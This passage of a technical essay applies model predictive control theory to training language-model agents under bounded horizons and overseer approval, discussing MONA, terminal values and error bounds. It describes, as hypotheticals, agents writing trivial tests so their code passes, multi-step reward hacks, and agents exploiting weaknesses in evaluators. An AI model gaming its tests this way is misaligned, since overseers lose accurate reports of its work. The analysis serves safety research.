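With C = 2, a window of three steps is enough and guarantees at most twice the optimal cost. A window of five steps lowers that bound to about 1.14 times the optimum. With C = 11, the formula gives 51 steps. In the payback example, moving costs 2 and staying costs 1 per step, so C = 2 and the formula gives three steps, which is exactly right.

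*Model Predictive Control for Constrained Linear Positive Systems on Graphs* (Schurig, Ohlin and colleagues, 2026) uses a later version from a textbook by Grüne and Pannek. That version omits the factor of 2 before ln(C − 1) and compares the window cost with the lowest stage cost available in each state.

| Controllability constant C | Steps required by Grüne and Rantzer | Steps required by the later formula |
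|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 6.4 | 22 | 12 |
| 11 | 51 | 27 |
| 41 | 301 | 152 |

An engineer can find a value for C without solving the full problem, because the cost of any known way to reach the target is an upper limit on the optimal cost. In the runaway system, a push of −2x reaches the target in one step and costs 41x² in total, including x² for being off target. The stage cost is never less than x², so C = 41 is safe. The formulas then require 301 or 152 steps, although four are enough. Using the controller's own window costs instead lowers C to 4.64 and the number of steps Grüne and Rantzer's formula requires to 13, so knowing more about the system shortens the required window far more than improving the formula does.

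Schurig and colleagues found C = 6.4 for a simulated network that moves goods through five stores to a destination, with limits on what the stores and links can hold. They calculated it from a simple rule that sends a fixed share of each store's goods along a single route. The formula required a window of 12 steps for stability, and they used 16 to guarantee a cost of at most about 1.9 times the optimum. The MPC controller's run had a cost of 56.5, compared with 112 for the simple rule, because it sent some goods along side routes in the first two steps.

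They describe the required window as conservative, because it has to cover every starting state. Its length also depends heavily on the stage cost. In their example, a high stage cost for goods waiting in the first store kept the window short, and other stage costs could have made it much longer.

Some systems can never reach a state with zero stage cost, so the window cost keeps growing with N and no C exists. Grüne and Rantzer handle this by subtracting a small allowance from every stage cost and guaranteeing only that the system gets near its target. In one of their examples, the controller cannot bring the distance below a fixed limit. If that limit is 1 and a distance of 2 is acceptable, C is 3 and the formula requires six steps. For a distance of 1.1, C is 12 and the formula requires 58 steps, almost ten times as many.

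### Language-model agents with limited lookahead

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, study the same problem in language-model agents. They consider an agent that looks k steps ahead, ignores all later rewards and breaks ties by a fixed local score. In their proposition, k is the window length N. If a task lasts H steps and the largest reward for any step is R, they prove that there are tasks in which this agent falls short of the optimum by at least

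R × ⌊(H − 1) / (k + 1)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. Their proof uses a series of forks. At each fork, both paths earn nothing for k steps, after which one pays R and the other pays nothing. Both then lead to the next fork. The agent sees a tie each time, and its local score prefers the wrong path. With R = 1 and H = 101, it loses 50 if it looks one step ahead and 10 if it looks nine steps ahead.

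The formula gives only a lower limit on the worst-case loss, so the loss need not shrink steadily as the agent looks further ahead. A small change to the task makes it much larger. Suppose the good path gives a reward of R at every remaining step once its rewards begin, while the other option leaves the agent where it is with no reward. The agent sees the same tie at every step and loses R(H − k), which is 92 with nine steps of lookahead. As in the payback example, looking further ahead barely helps until the window reaches the reward.

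Wang and colleagues do not assume that the local score contains any information about the future, so their result does not count against a one-step agent with good approval. In both versions of the task, an overseer who rated the good path even slightly higher would break the tie correctly.

Their main experiments use questions that an agent answers by following links in a database of facts, perhaps from a film to its director and then to the director's birthplace. The agent always receives a part of the database that contains a path to the answer, so missing information can't explain its failures. They compared four ways of choosing links:

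- Single step takes the link with the best local score.
- Beam search keeps the eight partial paths with the best total scores so far.
- Lookahead follows each option for two steps and adds up the scores.
- FLARE, their own method, searches three steps ahead, takes one step and then searches again.

The accuracies below are averages over four models and two agent frameworks, on three sets of questions. The last three rows combine the question sets.

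| | Single step | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on CWQ | 59.8% | 63.3% | 66.5% | 71.8% |
| Accuracy on WebQSP | 78.2% | 81.8% | 84.7% | 89.9% |
| Accuracy on GrailQA | 76.5% | 79.0% | 81.6% | 87.8% |
| Fell into a trap at the first step | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average step of the first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Reached the answer after an error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

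A trap is a link that has one of the best local scores but puts the answer out of reach or makes the path to it much longer. Beam search fell into traps more often than single step because it considers more paths but ranks them by the same local scores. When Wang and colleagues forced a correct first choice, the methods performed equally well, which suggests that much of the damage comes from the first choice. When they forced the agents into a trap, all the methods failed, but this is less informative because they had defined traps as choices with much worse prospects.

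The comparison between single-step and lookahead methods is the best evidence about bare windows, because both only add up local scores. Looking two steps ahead instead of one raised average accuracy by 5 to 7 percentage points. Lookahead's advantage over beam search was less consistent. On GrailQA, in one of the two frameworks, it did slightly worse with all four models.

FLARE's results are harder to interpret. It searches only one step further than lookahead, but it uses a language model to compare whole simulated paths instead of adding up scores. The model can consider how promising the end of a path looks, so its judgment works somewhat like a terminal value. FLARE's advantage may therefore come more from this judgment than from the longer window.

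Wang and colleagues also tested 200 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation where some reasonable-looking actions lead to dead ends. An agent using GPT-4o mini and a standard prompting method succeeded in 61.3% of tasks, and adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%. An agent trained with reinforcement learning reached 77.4%, less than one task below FLARE, which plans at run time. A tree search that committed to its whole plan reached 73.5%, about nine tasks below FLARE, which is weak evidence that replanning helps.

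The experiments used models from 2024, so the success rates are weak evidence of what current agents can do. The traps matter more because they come from local scores that ignore the future, and a stronger model helps only if its scores account for more of the future.

### The cost of recovery in office and coding work

For an agent that writes code or does office work, C would be the highest ratio of the cost of putting things right to the cost of leaving them alone for one more step, over all situations the agent might get into. Suppose a bug costs a company 1 per hour, and fixing it takes five hours of work that also costs 1 per hour. Fixing it then costs 10 in total, 5 for the work and 5 for the bug in the meantime, so C = 10. The window must be 44 hours by Grüne and Rantzer's formula and 23 by the later one. A direct comparison of the two options shows that 11 hours are enough, because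 leaving the bug alone for that long costs 11, which is more than fixing it.

The speed of recovery matters as much as its cost. Grüne and Rantzer show that C is finite if the stage cost always reflects how bad the state is and some sequence of actions shrinks that cost by a fixed proportion per step. If the first step of a repair costs twice as much as leaving things alone, and costs then halve at every step, C is 4 and their formula requires a window of ten steps. If costs instead fall by a tenth per step, C is 20 and the formula requires 117 steps.

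Office and coding tasks can easily violate both conditions. A security hole may do no harm until somebody exploits it, so the stage cost is zero while the future cost is large, and no finite C bounds the ratio of future cost to stage cost. The same problem arises in a coding task that gives no reward or penalty until the end. The agent may also be unable to recover, for instance if it deletes a database that has no backup, and the losses then continue however far ahead it looks.

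A control engineer can calculate C from a model of the plant or from a known recovery plan. In an office, the people who deal with failures can best estimate it. Records of past outages show what each hour of downtime cost and how long repairs took. But these records cover only past failures, while C has to hold for the worst state the agent could reach, which may be one that no person would have got into.

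Grüne and Rantzer point out that their conditions need to hold only along the paths the controller computes, so the controller can check them while running. Trainers could do something similar with recorded episodes by comparing the cost of each step with the costs that followed. They would use outcomes only to choose N, so the agent would get no direct credit for them. But the estimate can only be as good as the measured costs. For example, if an agent writes ten trivial tests, its code passes all of them and the records show nothing that needs repair.

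Trainers would face a conflict even if they knew C accurately. The formulas require a window of at least three steps when C is 2, and more when recovery is harder, but in the test-writing example two steps are already enough for the agent to profit from trivial tests. Wang and colleagues likewise warn that agents that plan better may become better at exploiting weaknesses in whatever evaluates them.

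## When a terminal cost guarantees stability

A short window can produce good behavior if the terminal cost accounts for what the window leaves out. *Constrained model predictive control* (Scokaert, Rawlings and colleagues, 2000) is the usual reference for the conditions a terminal cost has to meet. When those conditions hold, even a one-step window brings the system to its target.

### The terminal set and the decrease condition

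Every plan has to end in the terminal set, where some simple rule is good enough to run the system. Let κ(x) be the control that the rule applies in state x, and F(x) the terminal cost. There are two main conditions:

- From any state in the terminal set, the rule keeps the system in the set and stays within the limits on control.
- From any state x in the terminal set, the rule leads to a state x⁺ with F(x⁺) ≤ F(x) − ℓ(x, κ(x)), where ℓ is the stage cost.

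The second is the decrease condition, which requires F to fall at each step under the rule by at least the cost of that step. If F(x) is 50 and the next step costs 20, F at the next state can be at most 30. The total cost of following the rule forever is therefore at most F(x), so F(x) is an upper bound on the true cost-to-go.

Keviczky's version also requires a stage cost that is zero at the target and grows with distance from it, and a terminal cost that is zero at the target and never negative. *Stable MPC with maximal terminal sets and quadratic terminal costs* (Johansson and Taghavian, 2024) describes the easiest way to satisfy all these conditions: make every plan end exactly at the target, so that the terminal cost can be zero. The usual alternative for linear systems is to choose a linear rule, with its exact cost as the terminal cost F and the largest region in which it always keeps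 the system within its limits as the terminal set.

### Why the controller never runs out of plans

Suppose the window has three steps. The controller starts at x₀ and finds the plan a₀, a₁, a₂, which leads through x₁ and x₂ to x₃, a state in the terminal set. It carries out a₀ and, if the model is right, arrives at x₁.

The controller now needs a plan from x₁. It could reuse a₁ and a₂ to reach x₃, then apply the known rule once to reach a state x₄. This plan is allowed because the rule stays within the control limits and x₄ is still in the terminal set. A controller that has an allowed plan at the start will therefore have one at every later step, a property called recursive feasibility.

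The cost of the reused plan is easy to work out. Compared with the plan from x₀, it no longer includes the first stage cost or F(x₃), but it adds the stage cost of the rule's step and F(x₄):

cost of the reused plan = V_N(x₀) − ℓ(x₀, a₀) + [ ℓ(x₃, κ(x₃)) + F(x₄) − F(x₃) ]

Here V_N(x) is the lowest window cost from x, now including the terminal cost. The decrease condition makes the bracket zero or negative. The best plan from x₁ costs no more than the reused one, so

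V_N(x₁) ≤ V_N(x₀) − ℓ(x₀, a₀)

Every step lowers the window cost by at least that step's stage cost. Since the window cost cannot go below zero, all the stage costs of the run add up to at most V_N(x₀). They must therefore shrink toward zero, and a stage cost near zero means the system is near its target. For stability in the strict ε-δ sense, Keviczky also assumes that V_N is continuous near the target and that the controller can find a plan from every state close to it.

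This is the inequality that Grüne and Rantzer used for windows without a terminal cost, with α = 1, and it now holds for every window length. The bound means something different here because a terminal cost that meets the decrease condition makes the window cost at least the true optimum, whereas without a terminal cost it was at most the true optimum. The actual cost of the run lies between the true optimum and the window cost.

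The proof uses optimality only to show that the new plan costs no more than the reused one. A controller can therefore stop its search early and the window cost will still fall, provided that it uses the reused plan if it finds nothing better. This is useful for the comparison with training, which rarely finds the best policy.

### The runaway system with a terminal cost

Without a terminal cost, the controller of the runaway system (next state 2x + u, stage cost x² + 10u²) needed a window of four steps. Now add a terminal cost of Px². There are no limits on the push u yet, so every state can belong to the terminal set. The decrease condition requires a push with

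P(2x + u)² + x² + 10u² ≤ Px²

The best push reduces the left side to [1 + 40P/(10 + P)] x², so the condition becomes P² − 31P − 10 ≥ 0. This holds when P is at least about 31.3, and the lowest possible cost of the whole run is also about 31.3x².

A controller with a one-step window multiplies x by 20/(10 + P) at each step. The system is therefore stable for any P above 10, which shows that the decrease condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary. The table gives results for a starting state of 1. The planned cost is the window cost at the start, including the terminal cost.

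| Terminal weight P | Each step multiplies x by | Planned cost | Actual total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 21.0 | unlimited |
| 11 | 0.95 | 22.0 | 128.8 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 27.7 | 33.8 |
| 31.3 | 0.48 | 31.3 | 31.3 |
| 41 | 0.39 | 33.2 | 31.7 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 37.4 | 35.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 40.6 | 40.2 |

When P is at least 31.3, the run never costs more than the controller planned. Below that it does, and at P = 11 it costs almost six times as much as planned. But a very high P is wasteful. At P = 1,000, the penalty on any remaining distance is so large that the controller pushes almost all the way to the target in one step, and the run costs 28% more than necessary.

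A weight of 20 is too optimistic to satisfy the condition, yet it gives a lower cost than 100 or 1,000. The case for pessimism is therefore that it makes the cost more predictable, even though it doesn't always perform better. With P = 20, an engineer who did not already know the system well could not have told in advance whether the cost would be 33.8 or, as with P = 11, several times the planned amount.

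A longer window reduces the extra cost caused by a pessimistic terminal cost. With P = 1,000 and a window of two steps, the run's total cost is 31.7, about 1% above the optimum. When the decrease condition holds everywhere, adding a step to the window never raises the planned cost, so the bound on the actual cost never gets looser.

### What an overseer may promise

The terminal value V̂ is minus the terminal cost, so the inequality turns around. For every state s, some available action a has to satisfy

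V̂(s) ≤ r(s, a) + γ E[V̂(s′)]

An overseer who rates a state at 0.7 must be able to point to an action that earns 0.7 in immediate reward and discounted rating of the next state together. With N = 1, the agent chooses the action with the highest such total, so its own action satisfies the inequality too. Applying the inequality again at each later state gives

V̂(s₀) ≤ E[ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵀ⁻¹ r_T₋₁ + γᵀ V̂(s_T) ]

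If the episode ends at step T and finished tasks have a value of zero, the last term disappears, and the agent's expected return is at least what the overseer predicted at the start. This result holds without a target state or a stage cost that grows with distance from it, so it applies to ordinary training tasks, where stability has little meaning. The agent only has to find an action that scores at least V̂(s), such as the overseer's own suggestion, rather than the best action.

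Ending the episode matters more in training than in control. Suppose a research project earns a reward of 1 when it is finished, there is no discount or deadline, and the overseer always rates the unfinished project at 1. An agent that does nothing satisfies the inequality, because 0 + 1 ≥ 1, and it can do this every day without ever finishing. Control theory avoids this problem because costs are never negative. A terminal cost can represent future costs but never a future gain, so a controller cannot justify a step by a gain that it keeps postponing. In training, a deadline solves the problem, as does a discount factor below 1 with bounded ratings. A small penalty for each step also shows that the rating is too high, because doing nothing then fails the inequality, since −0.01 + 1 is less than 1.

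Rating every state too low rather than too high isn't enough to meet the condition. Suppose an agent can hand in a draft report now for 0.6 or collect more data first. With the data and a good analysis, the report would earn 0.9. The overseer rates the state with data at 0.7, which is too low, and would rate the state after the analysis at only 0.2 because they can't follow the statistics. The agent collects the data because 0.7 is more than 0.6. It must then choose between the analysis, rated at 0.2, and handing in the draft late for 0.3. It hands in the draft and earns half of what it could have earned at the start.

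Both ratings were below the 0.9 that the agent could have earned, but the first, 0.7, was based on a step that the same overseer would later reject. Johansson and Taghavian summarize the decrease condition as essentially requiring an upper bound on the cost-to-go. The condition implies such a bound but is stronger, because it also requires the overseer's ratings to be consistent from one step to the next.

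Pessimistic ratings can satisfy the condition and still make the guarantee worthless. If rewards are never negative, an overseer can satisfy the inequality everywhere by rating every state at zero. The agent is then certain to earn at least zero, as any policy would, and it ignores everything beyond its next reward.

Cheng and colleagues also prefer pessimistic estimates, and they point out that researchers in planning prefer optimistic ones. A search algorithm usually uses an estimate that never understates the value of a state, so that it doesn't discard the best route before exploring it. The algorithm can tolerate optimism because it goes on to check the promising routes, but an agent with a short window acts on the estimate and discovers the mistake only after it has moved.

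### MONA's two theorems

Farquhar and colleagues prove two results about MONA in which this condition holds exactly. In the first, Theorem C.3, approval is the value of the next state under an optimal policy. The agent then maximizes r plus this value, as in the Bellman equation, so it learns an optimal policy. They call this an existence proof because it shows that good enough approval could lead MONA to the best policy for any task.

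In Theorem C.4, approval is the value of the next state under some expert's policy π, which need not be optimal. The theorem shows that the agent's expected return is at least as high as the expert's from every state. For the expert's own action, the reward r(s, π(s)) plus the expert's value of the next state equals the expert's value of the current state. The decrease condition therefore holds with equality, the known rule is to do what the expert would do, and every state belongs to the terminal set. The proof relies on the policy improvement theorem from reinforcement learning, which uses the same step-by-step substitution as the inequality above.

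The runaway system shows how much one step of optimization can improve on a crude rule. The crude rule of pushing by −2x reaches the target immediately, at a cost of 41x². A controller with a one-step window and P = 41 plans as if it will follow this rule from the next state onward. But it optimizes again at each state, and its total cost is 31.7x². That is about 1% above the optimum, compared with 31% for the crude rule. Farquhar and colleagues similarly describe MONA as a one-step improvement on the expert, and imitation as a "0-step" improvement. They conclude that MONA could in principle produce agents that outperform any human.

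The decrease condition extends the second theorem to overseers who don't know the exact value of any policy. An overseer's ratings can be too low, as long as the overseer can name a continuation that supports each one. The guarantee is weaker, because it ensures only that the agent does at least as well as the ratings, which may be below the expert's real performance.

None of this guarantees that the agent will find strategies the overseer cannot foresee. Suppose, for illustration, that a Go expert would win 55% of games after the usual move and 45% after AlphaGo's move 37, while AlphaGo would win 65% after move 37. If approval reflects how the expert would play on, the agent chooses the usual move. The guarantee still holds, since the agent does at least as well as the expert, but the agent has passed up the better move. The expert is right to rate move 37 lower, because it is worse for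 a player who doesn't know how to follow it up.

Farquhar and colleagues think that basing approval on how the overseer would continue is one of the safest options, but probably too conservative. They expect it will often be better for the overseer to predict how useful an action will be if the agent continues, because people can evaluate plans that they couldn't have made or carried out. Such approval allows more surprising strategies because it assumes the agent has the skill to carry them out. For example, an expert who understood the idea behind move 37 could rate it at 65%. But this rating satisfies the decrease condition only if the agent can follow up the move, and the overseer can no longer check that by naming the next moves.

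An agent can also learn some of these strategies with a window of several steps. If it looks N steps ahead, it can make a move the overseer doesn't understand, as long as the benefit appears within those N steps or the window ends in a position the overseer recognizes as strong. But because the overseer doesn't have to understand the steps, they could also be a multi-step reward hack.

### Naming the continuation

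In control, the known rule is a formula, and an engineer can check the decrease condition before the controller runs. An overseer who rates an action eight out of ten may have no continuation in mind, and might choose that rating because the action looks like what good programmers do.

Trainers could test this by asking the overseer what to do next and what rating the resulting state would deserve. Suppose the overseer rates a half-finished database migration at 0.8 because "the rest is routine". The overseer would next run a conversion script, but rates the state after the script at 0.5 because nobody could undo the changes from there. If the script earns no reward itself, 0.8 was too high, unless the overseer can name a better next step.

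A language-model overseer can answer such questions about thousands of states, which makes the test much cheaper than with people. But the decrease condition concerns the state that the action actually leads to. A model that misjudges the script as harmless will probably make the same mistake both times, so its ratings will look consistent. To catch this error, trainers would have to run the proposed continuation on a sample of states. They could use the results to decide whether to trust the overseer, without feeding them into the agent's reward.

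People and models may also name a continuation that they could not carry out reliably. If the overseer's next step works only 70% of the time, the expectation in the inequality has to include the 30% of cases where it fails. An expert used to imagining the successful case will tend to leave out the failures.

### Outside familiar states

Limon, Ferramosca and colleagues (2024), in *Model Predictive Control for setpoint tracking*, use the same system, 2x + u, with the push limited to between −1 and 1. From a state of exactly 1, the system runs away unless the push is −1 forever, and even that only holds it at 1. Beyond 1, no allowed push can stop it from moving further out.

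With the earlier stage cost, the best rule without limits is to push by about −1.52x. This rule stays within the limit when the distance from the target is at most 0.66, so the states in that range form its terminal set. The terminal cost of 31.3x² is exact inside this set but underestimates the true cost outside it.

| State x | Cost according to 31.3x² | Lowest possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 11.3 | 11.3 |
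| 0.90 | 25.4 | 32.7 |
| 0.99 | 30.7 | 68.9 |
| 1.01 | 31.9 | unlimited |

The estimate rises by about 1 between the states 0.99 and 1.01, although the system can recover from only one of them. Checking the formula at many states below 0.66 would not reveal the problem, because the formula is exact there.

A human or model overseer could be in the same position. Someone who has reviewed hundreds of ordinary database changes may rate them very accurately, but a change that also deletes the last backup might look almost the same to them. They would then rate it only slightly lower, even though recovery is no longer possible. This error is more likely with a capable agent, which can reach states that no person has worked in.

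One response is to rate every state lower, which here means raising the terminal cost. In the limited system, a terminal cost of 64x² satisfies the decrease condition up to a distance of 0.9, and 558x² satisfies it up to 0.99. The higher weight is safe in more states but much too pessimistic in the familiar ones, partly because a single weight P sets the cost everywhere. An overseer could be pessimistic only about unfamiliar states, but would first have to notice that they are unfamiliar.

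### A veto on where windows may end

The other response is to use the terminal set itself. Trainers could define the set of states from which a person could take over the work, and not reinforce any action whose window ends outside it. For a coding agent, these might be states in which the tests pass, the version history is intact and a backup exists. The overseer's ratings then need to be reliable only within this set.

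Such a veto is less strict when the window is longer. In the limited system, a controller whose plans must end within 0.66 of the target can find a plan from states up to 0.83 with a one-step window, 0.91 with two steps and 0.96 with three. In a two-dimensional example from Johansson and Taghavian, even a 24-step window lets the controller work in only part of the region where the system can be kept within its limits. They solve this by computing a terminal cost that is valid throughout that region, so that a one-step window covers all of it.

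A state can also be safe without allowing any progress, like the state of 1 in the limited system. An agent that always ends its windows in safe states may therefore get nothing done, so the veto needs to be paired with a terminal value that rewards progress.

The guarantee that a plan always exists depends on the system doing what the model predicts. Suppose the limited system is at 0.82 and the controller plans to reach 0.64 in one step, but a disturbance leaves the system at 0.84. No allowed push can now bring it within 0.66 in one step, so the controller has no valid plan, although two steps would have been enough. In *Relaxed Logarithmic Barrier Function Based Model Predictive Control of Linear Systems*, Feller and Ebenbauer (2015) warn that disturbances or faulty sensors can make the whole algorithm crash in this way, and add that engineers typically don't use terminal sets.

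Their own method replaces the hard limits with penalties that grow steeply near a limit and continue beyond it. A plan then always exists, and they prove that the system can be stable without a terminal set. The controller may exceed a limit, but they show how to calculate and control the largest violation. A trainer could similarly replace a veto with a steep penalty, so that the agent still has a reason to choose the least bad option after an accident. The penalty would have to be larger than anything the agent could gain by breaking the rule, which is hard to ensure when nobody knows the highest measured reward the agent could get.

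A change of target causes a similar problem. Limon and colleagues describe a controller with a three-step window that must end exactly at its target. When the target moves to the other side of the region, the controller can't reach it in three steps, so it has no plan. Limon and colleagues let the controller choose a temporary target within reach and add a cost for its distance from the real one. If a user changes the request halfway through a task, an agent under a veto would also need permission to end its window in a safe state that belongs to neither the old request nor the new one.

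An MPC controller requires its plan to end in the terminal set, but the system usually doesn't reach that planned end because the controller replans first. The system can therefore be outside the set for some time, as long as it could get back within N steps. Applying the veto to the states an agent actually reached in recorded episodes would be much stricter. A new window begins at every step, so every state from step N onward ends some window, and the agent would have to stay in the set from then on, however long the window is.

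Suppose an agent must take a server offline for two steps to upgrade it, and any state with the server offline is outside the set. A controller with a three-step window could plan the upgrade, but a training veto on every recorded window would forbid it. To allow temporary departures like this, trainers could check the agent's state only every N steps, or check at each step whether the agent could still return to the set in time. The second option is closer to MPC but harder for an overseer to judge.

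### When the estimate can be almost anything

A long enough window can also guarantee stability without the decrease condition. Jadbabaie and Hauser (2005), in *On the stability of receding horizon control with a general terminal cost*, prove this for any nonnegative terminal cost in systems with limits on control. They show it for no terminal cost and for a terminal cost that is an upper bound on the cost of the whole future, then use a "sandwiching argument" to cover the general case. Hauser (2001), in *On the stability of unconstrained receding horizon control*, contrasts this with earlier results in which a suitable terminal cost guarantees stability for any window length.

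For example, in the runaway system without limits, a four-step window means that each step multiplies x by 0.84 if P = 0 and by 0.48 if P = 1,000. Weights in between give factors in between, so the system settles for any P in this range. With a one-step window, it settles only if P is above 10.

The theorem guarantees that a long enough window exists, but it doesn't give a length that an engineer could use for any system. In 2006, Keviczky listed lower bounds on the window for general terminal costs among the results the theory still lacked.

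Lengthening the window is of little use to trainers who use bounded horizons to prevent reward hacking. A longer window makes a poor estimate less harmful by reducing its influence on what the agent does, but it also reduces the influence of a good estimate. In the programming task, a window of just two steps is enough to bring back the trivial tests, however accurately the overseer rates them.

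## Errors in the estimate and errors in the reward

An overseer's ratings will usually be somewhat wrong, and the measured reward may be too. A longer window gives the rewards more weight and the ratings less, which suggests choosing the window's length by comparing the two errors. This is simple for errors in the ratings but harder for errors in the reward.

### What a wrong terminal value can cost

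Suppose the stage rewards are correct and the terminal value V̂ is always within ε of the optimal value-to-go V∗. A plan's total includes V̂ with weight γᴺ, so the error in V̂ changes that total by at most γᴺε. In the worst case, V̂ is too high at the end of a bad plan and too low at the end of the best one. The agent may then choose a first action that is worse than the best one by up to 2γᴺε.

It can make a mistake of this size at every step. Since 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the agent's expected return falls short of the optimum by at most

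2γᴺε / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the bound is 18 for N = 1, 11.8 for N = 5 and 2.4 for N = 20. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 10, so the bounds for N = 1 and N = 5 add no information. A longer window also helps less when later rewards matter more. With γ = 0.99, the bound falls only from 198 to 164 between N = 1 and N = 20.

*Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018), a paper on planning with learned value functions, takes the one-step case from a 1996 textbook by Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis and adds that the loss can reach this bound. Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018) construct an example in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*. At every step, an agent moves either to a free state or to one that costs 1. The true cost-to-go is 0 from a free state and 1 from a costly one, but the estimate is slightly above 0.5 for free states and slightly below 0.5 for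 costly ones. This error of about 0.5 is just enough to reverse their order. With a one-step window and γ = 0.9, the agent always moves to the costly state, and its total cost is 9, which equals the bound. A two-step window includes the cost of the next state, so the agent always chooses the free one.

The bound uses the largest error in any state, but an equal error in every state does no harm in an endless task, because only differences between errors can change a decision.

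### One step of the plan or all of it

*Plan Online, Learn Offline* also gives a much stronger bound for longer windows, 2γᴺε/(1 − γᴺ). For N = 5 in the example above, the bound is 2.9 instead of 11.8. Sun and colleagues prove a bound of the same form. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025), a paper on combining MPC with learned values, repeats it with extra terms for errors in the model and for a search that misses the best plan.

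The proof in *Plan Online, Learn Offline* assumes that the agent follows its planned path for N steps. This is correct if the agent carries out all N steps before planning again, but a receding-horizon agent plans again after the first step.

A small example shows that the stronger bound can fail for such an agent. Suppose an agent has finished a report and can either hand it in or spend another step on it, which costs 1 and improves nothing. There are no costs or rewards after the report is in, so the true value is 0 in every state. The agent has a window of five steps and γ = 0.9. At the end of the window, the report will be five steps old if the agent hands it in now and four steps old if it delays by one step. The overseer overrates a four-step-old report by 1 and underrates every other state by 1.

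Handing in the report now has an estimated total of −0.59. Delaying by one step has a total of −1 + 0.59 = −0.41, and longer delays have lower totals than either. The agent therefore plans to delay once and then hand in the report. But it faces the same choice after each delay, so it keeps delaying and loses 10 in total. If it had carried out its whole plan, it would have lost 1. A loss of 10 is within the bound of 11.8 but exceeds the bound of 2.9. If each delay reduced the reward by just under 1.18, the loss would approach 11.8, so no smaller bound could hold for every receding-horizon agent.

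Sun and colleagues assume that one policy can minimize the cost of the window from every state. No such policy exists here, because a fixed policy that delays once in this state will delay there every time.

### Rating the agent's own future

Farquhar and colleagues often prefer that the overseer predict how useful an action will be when the agent itself continues. These ratings estimate the value of the current policy instead of the optimal value. Training then improves the policy, the overseer has to estimate the value of the new one, and the process repeats. Reinforcement learning researchers call this loop approximate policy iteration.

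Errors can do more damage here. *TD-M(PC)²* quotes the standard bound for one-step windows, under which the loss eventually stays below 2γε/(1 − γ)², where ε is now the largest error about the current policy. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, this is 180, ten times the earlier figure. *The Role of Lookahead and Approximate Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the analysis to longer windows. If the error has the same size in every round and the search is exact, the result comes to

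2γᴺε / [(1 − γ)(1 − γᴺ)]

This is again 180 for N = 1, but 28.8 for N = 5 and 2.8 for N = 20. These are worst cases, in which the errors always favor the wrong action. They still suggest that overseers who predict the agent's behavior need to be more accurate than overseers who judge by a fixed standard, especially when the window is short.

### Long tasks without a discount

Without discounting, γ is 1 and all these bounds are infinite. For a task that ends after T steps, we can instead add up the possible loss at each step. The agent can lose up to 2ε per step, except in the last N steps, where the window reaches the end of the task and no estimate is needed. The total loss is therefore at most 2ε(T − N).

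In a 100-step task where success earns 1, an agent with a one-step window needs ratings accurate to about 0.0005 to guarantee a loss of at most 0.1. With a ten-step window, the ratings must be accurate to about 0.0006, so the longer window hardly helps. In MONA's two-step programming task, an accuracy of 0.05 would be enough. The bound makes a one-step window look reasonable for short tasks but gives almost no assurance for long ones.

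Control problems often avoid this difficulty. Bertsekas (2022) notes in *Topics in Reinforcement Learning* that undiscounted problems typically include a final state where costs stop. When a controller brings the system toward such a state, the end of the window is closer to it than the start is, so an error at the end matters less.

In the runaway system, using a terminal weight of 20 instead of the exact 31.3 raises the cost of a run by 8% with a one-step window, but by only 0.4% with a two-step window. Each further step reduces a small error in the weight to about 23% of its size, even though there is no discount.

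Kunisch and Pfeiffer (2020), in *The Effect of the Terminal Penalty in Receding Horizon Control*, prove a similar result for a class of continuous-time systems that a controller has to bring to a steady state. The effect of a wrong terminal cost shrinks exponentially as the window grows, at a rate that depends on how fast the optimally controlled system settles. This holds even with a terminal cost of zero. But the result applies only near the steady state and for long enough windows. The controller also has to carry out some minimum stretch of each plan before replanning, so the result doesn't cover a controller that replans almost continuously.

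Errors that don't shrink near the target are harder to tolerate. In *A Performance Bound for Model Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Beckenbach and Streif (2021) point out that earlier bounds for discounted problems don't exist without the discount, and they prove an undiscounted bound for a controller that keeps updating its terminal cost. Their bound requires a long enough window and an error in each update of at most a fixed fraction of the stage cost in that state. If a known controller can settle the system with a total cost of at most twice the current stage cost, the fraction has to be below 10%. If that total can reach ten times the stage cost, the limit falls to 2.4%.

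This condition is demanding for an overseer. The stage cost approaches zero near the target, so the error must too. In a coding project, the overseer would have to judge almost finished work far more accurately than early drafts. An overseer could plausibly do this if only routine checks remain, but less plausibly if the last step is a release that could reveal a serious fault.

### When the reward is wrong too

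Now suppose that the measured reward at each step can differ from the intended reward by up to δ. The terminal value still estimates the intended value-to-go, with an error of at most ε. The total for a plan can then be wrong by

δ(1 + γ + … + γᴺ⁻¹) + γᴺε = γᴺε + (1 − γᴺ) δ/(1 − γ)

The agent can again lose twice this amount at every step, so its loss is at most

2/(1 − γ) × [ γᴺε + (1 − γᴺ) δ/(1 − γ) ]

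This formula follows by the same steps as before, but it is not a published theorem. The bracket is a weighted average of ε and δ/(1 − γ), where δ/(1 − γ) is the discounted sum of the reward error over an endless run. Each extra step in the window moves weight from ε to δ/(1 − γ). The bound is lowest for a very long window if ε is larger and for N = 1 if δ/(1 − γ) is larger, so an intermediate length is never best.

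The formula above overstates the damage that reward errors do in long windows, so it supports one-step training less than it seems to when the measured reward is less reliable than the overseer. An agent with an endless window finds the policy with the highest measured return. Each policy's measured return differs from its intended return by at most δ/(1 − γ), so the agent loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ). The formula gives 2δ/(1 − γ)², which is ten times as much when γ = 0.9.

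A more careful calculation gives a sharper bound for every N. Let W_N(s) be the highest total the agent can plan from s, using measured rewards and the terminal value. When the agent takes the first step of its plan, its measured reward is W_N(s_t) − γW_N₋₁(s_t₊₁). Adding this up over the run gives its measured return:

W_N(s₀) + Σ γᵗ [ W_N(s_t) − W_N₋₁(s_t) ], summing from t = 1

The loss then has three parts:

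- W_N(s₀) can be lower than the optimal value by up to (1 − γᴺ) δ/(1 − γ) + γᴺε.
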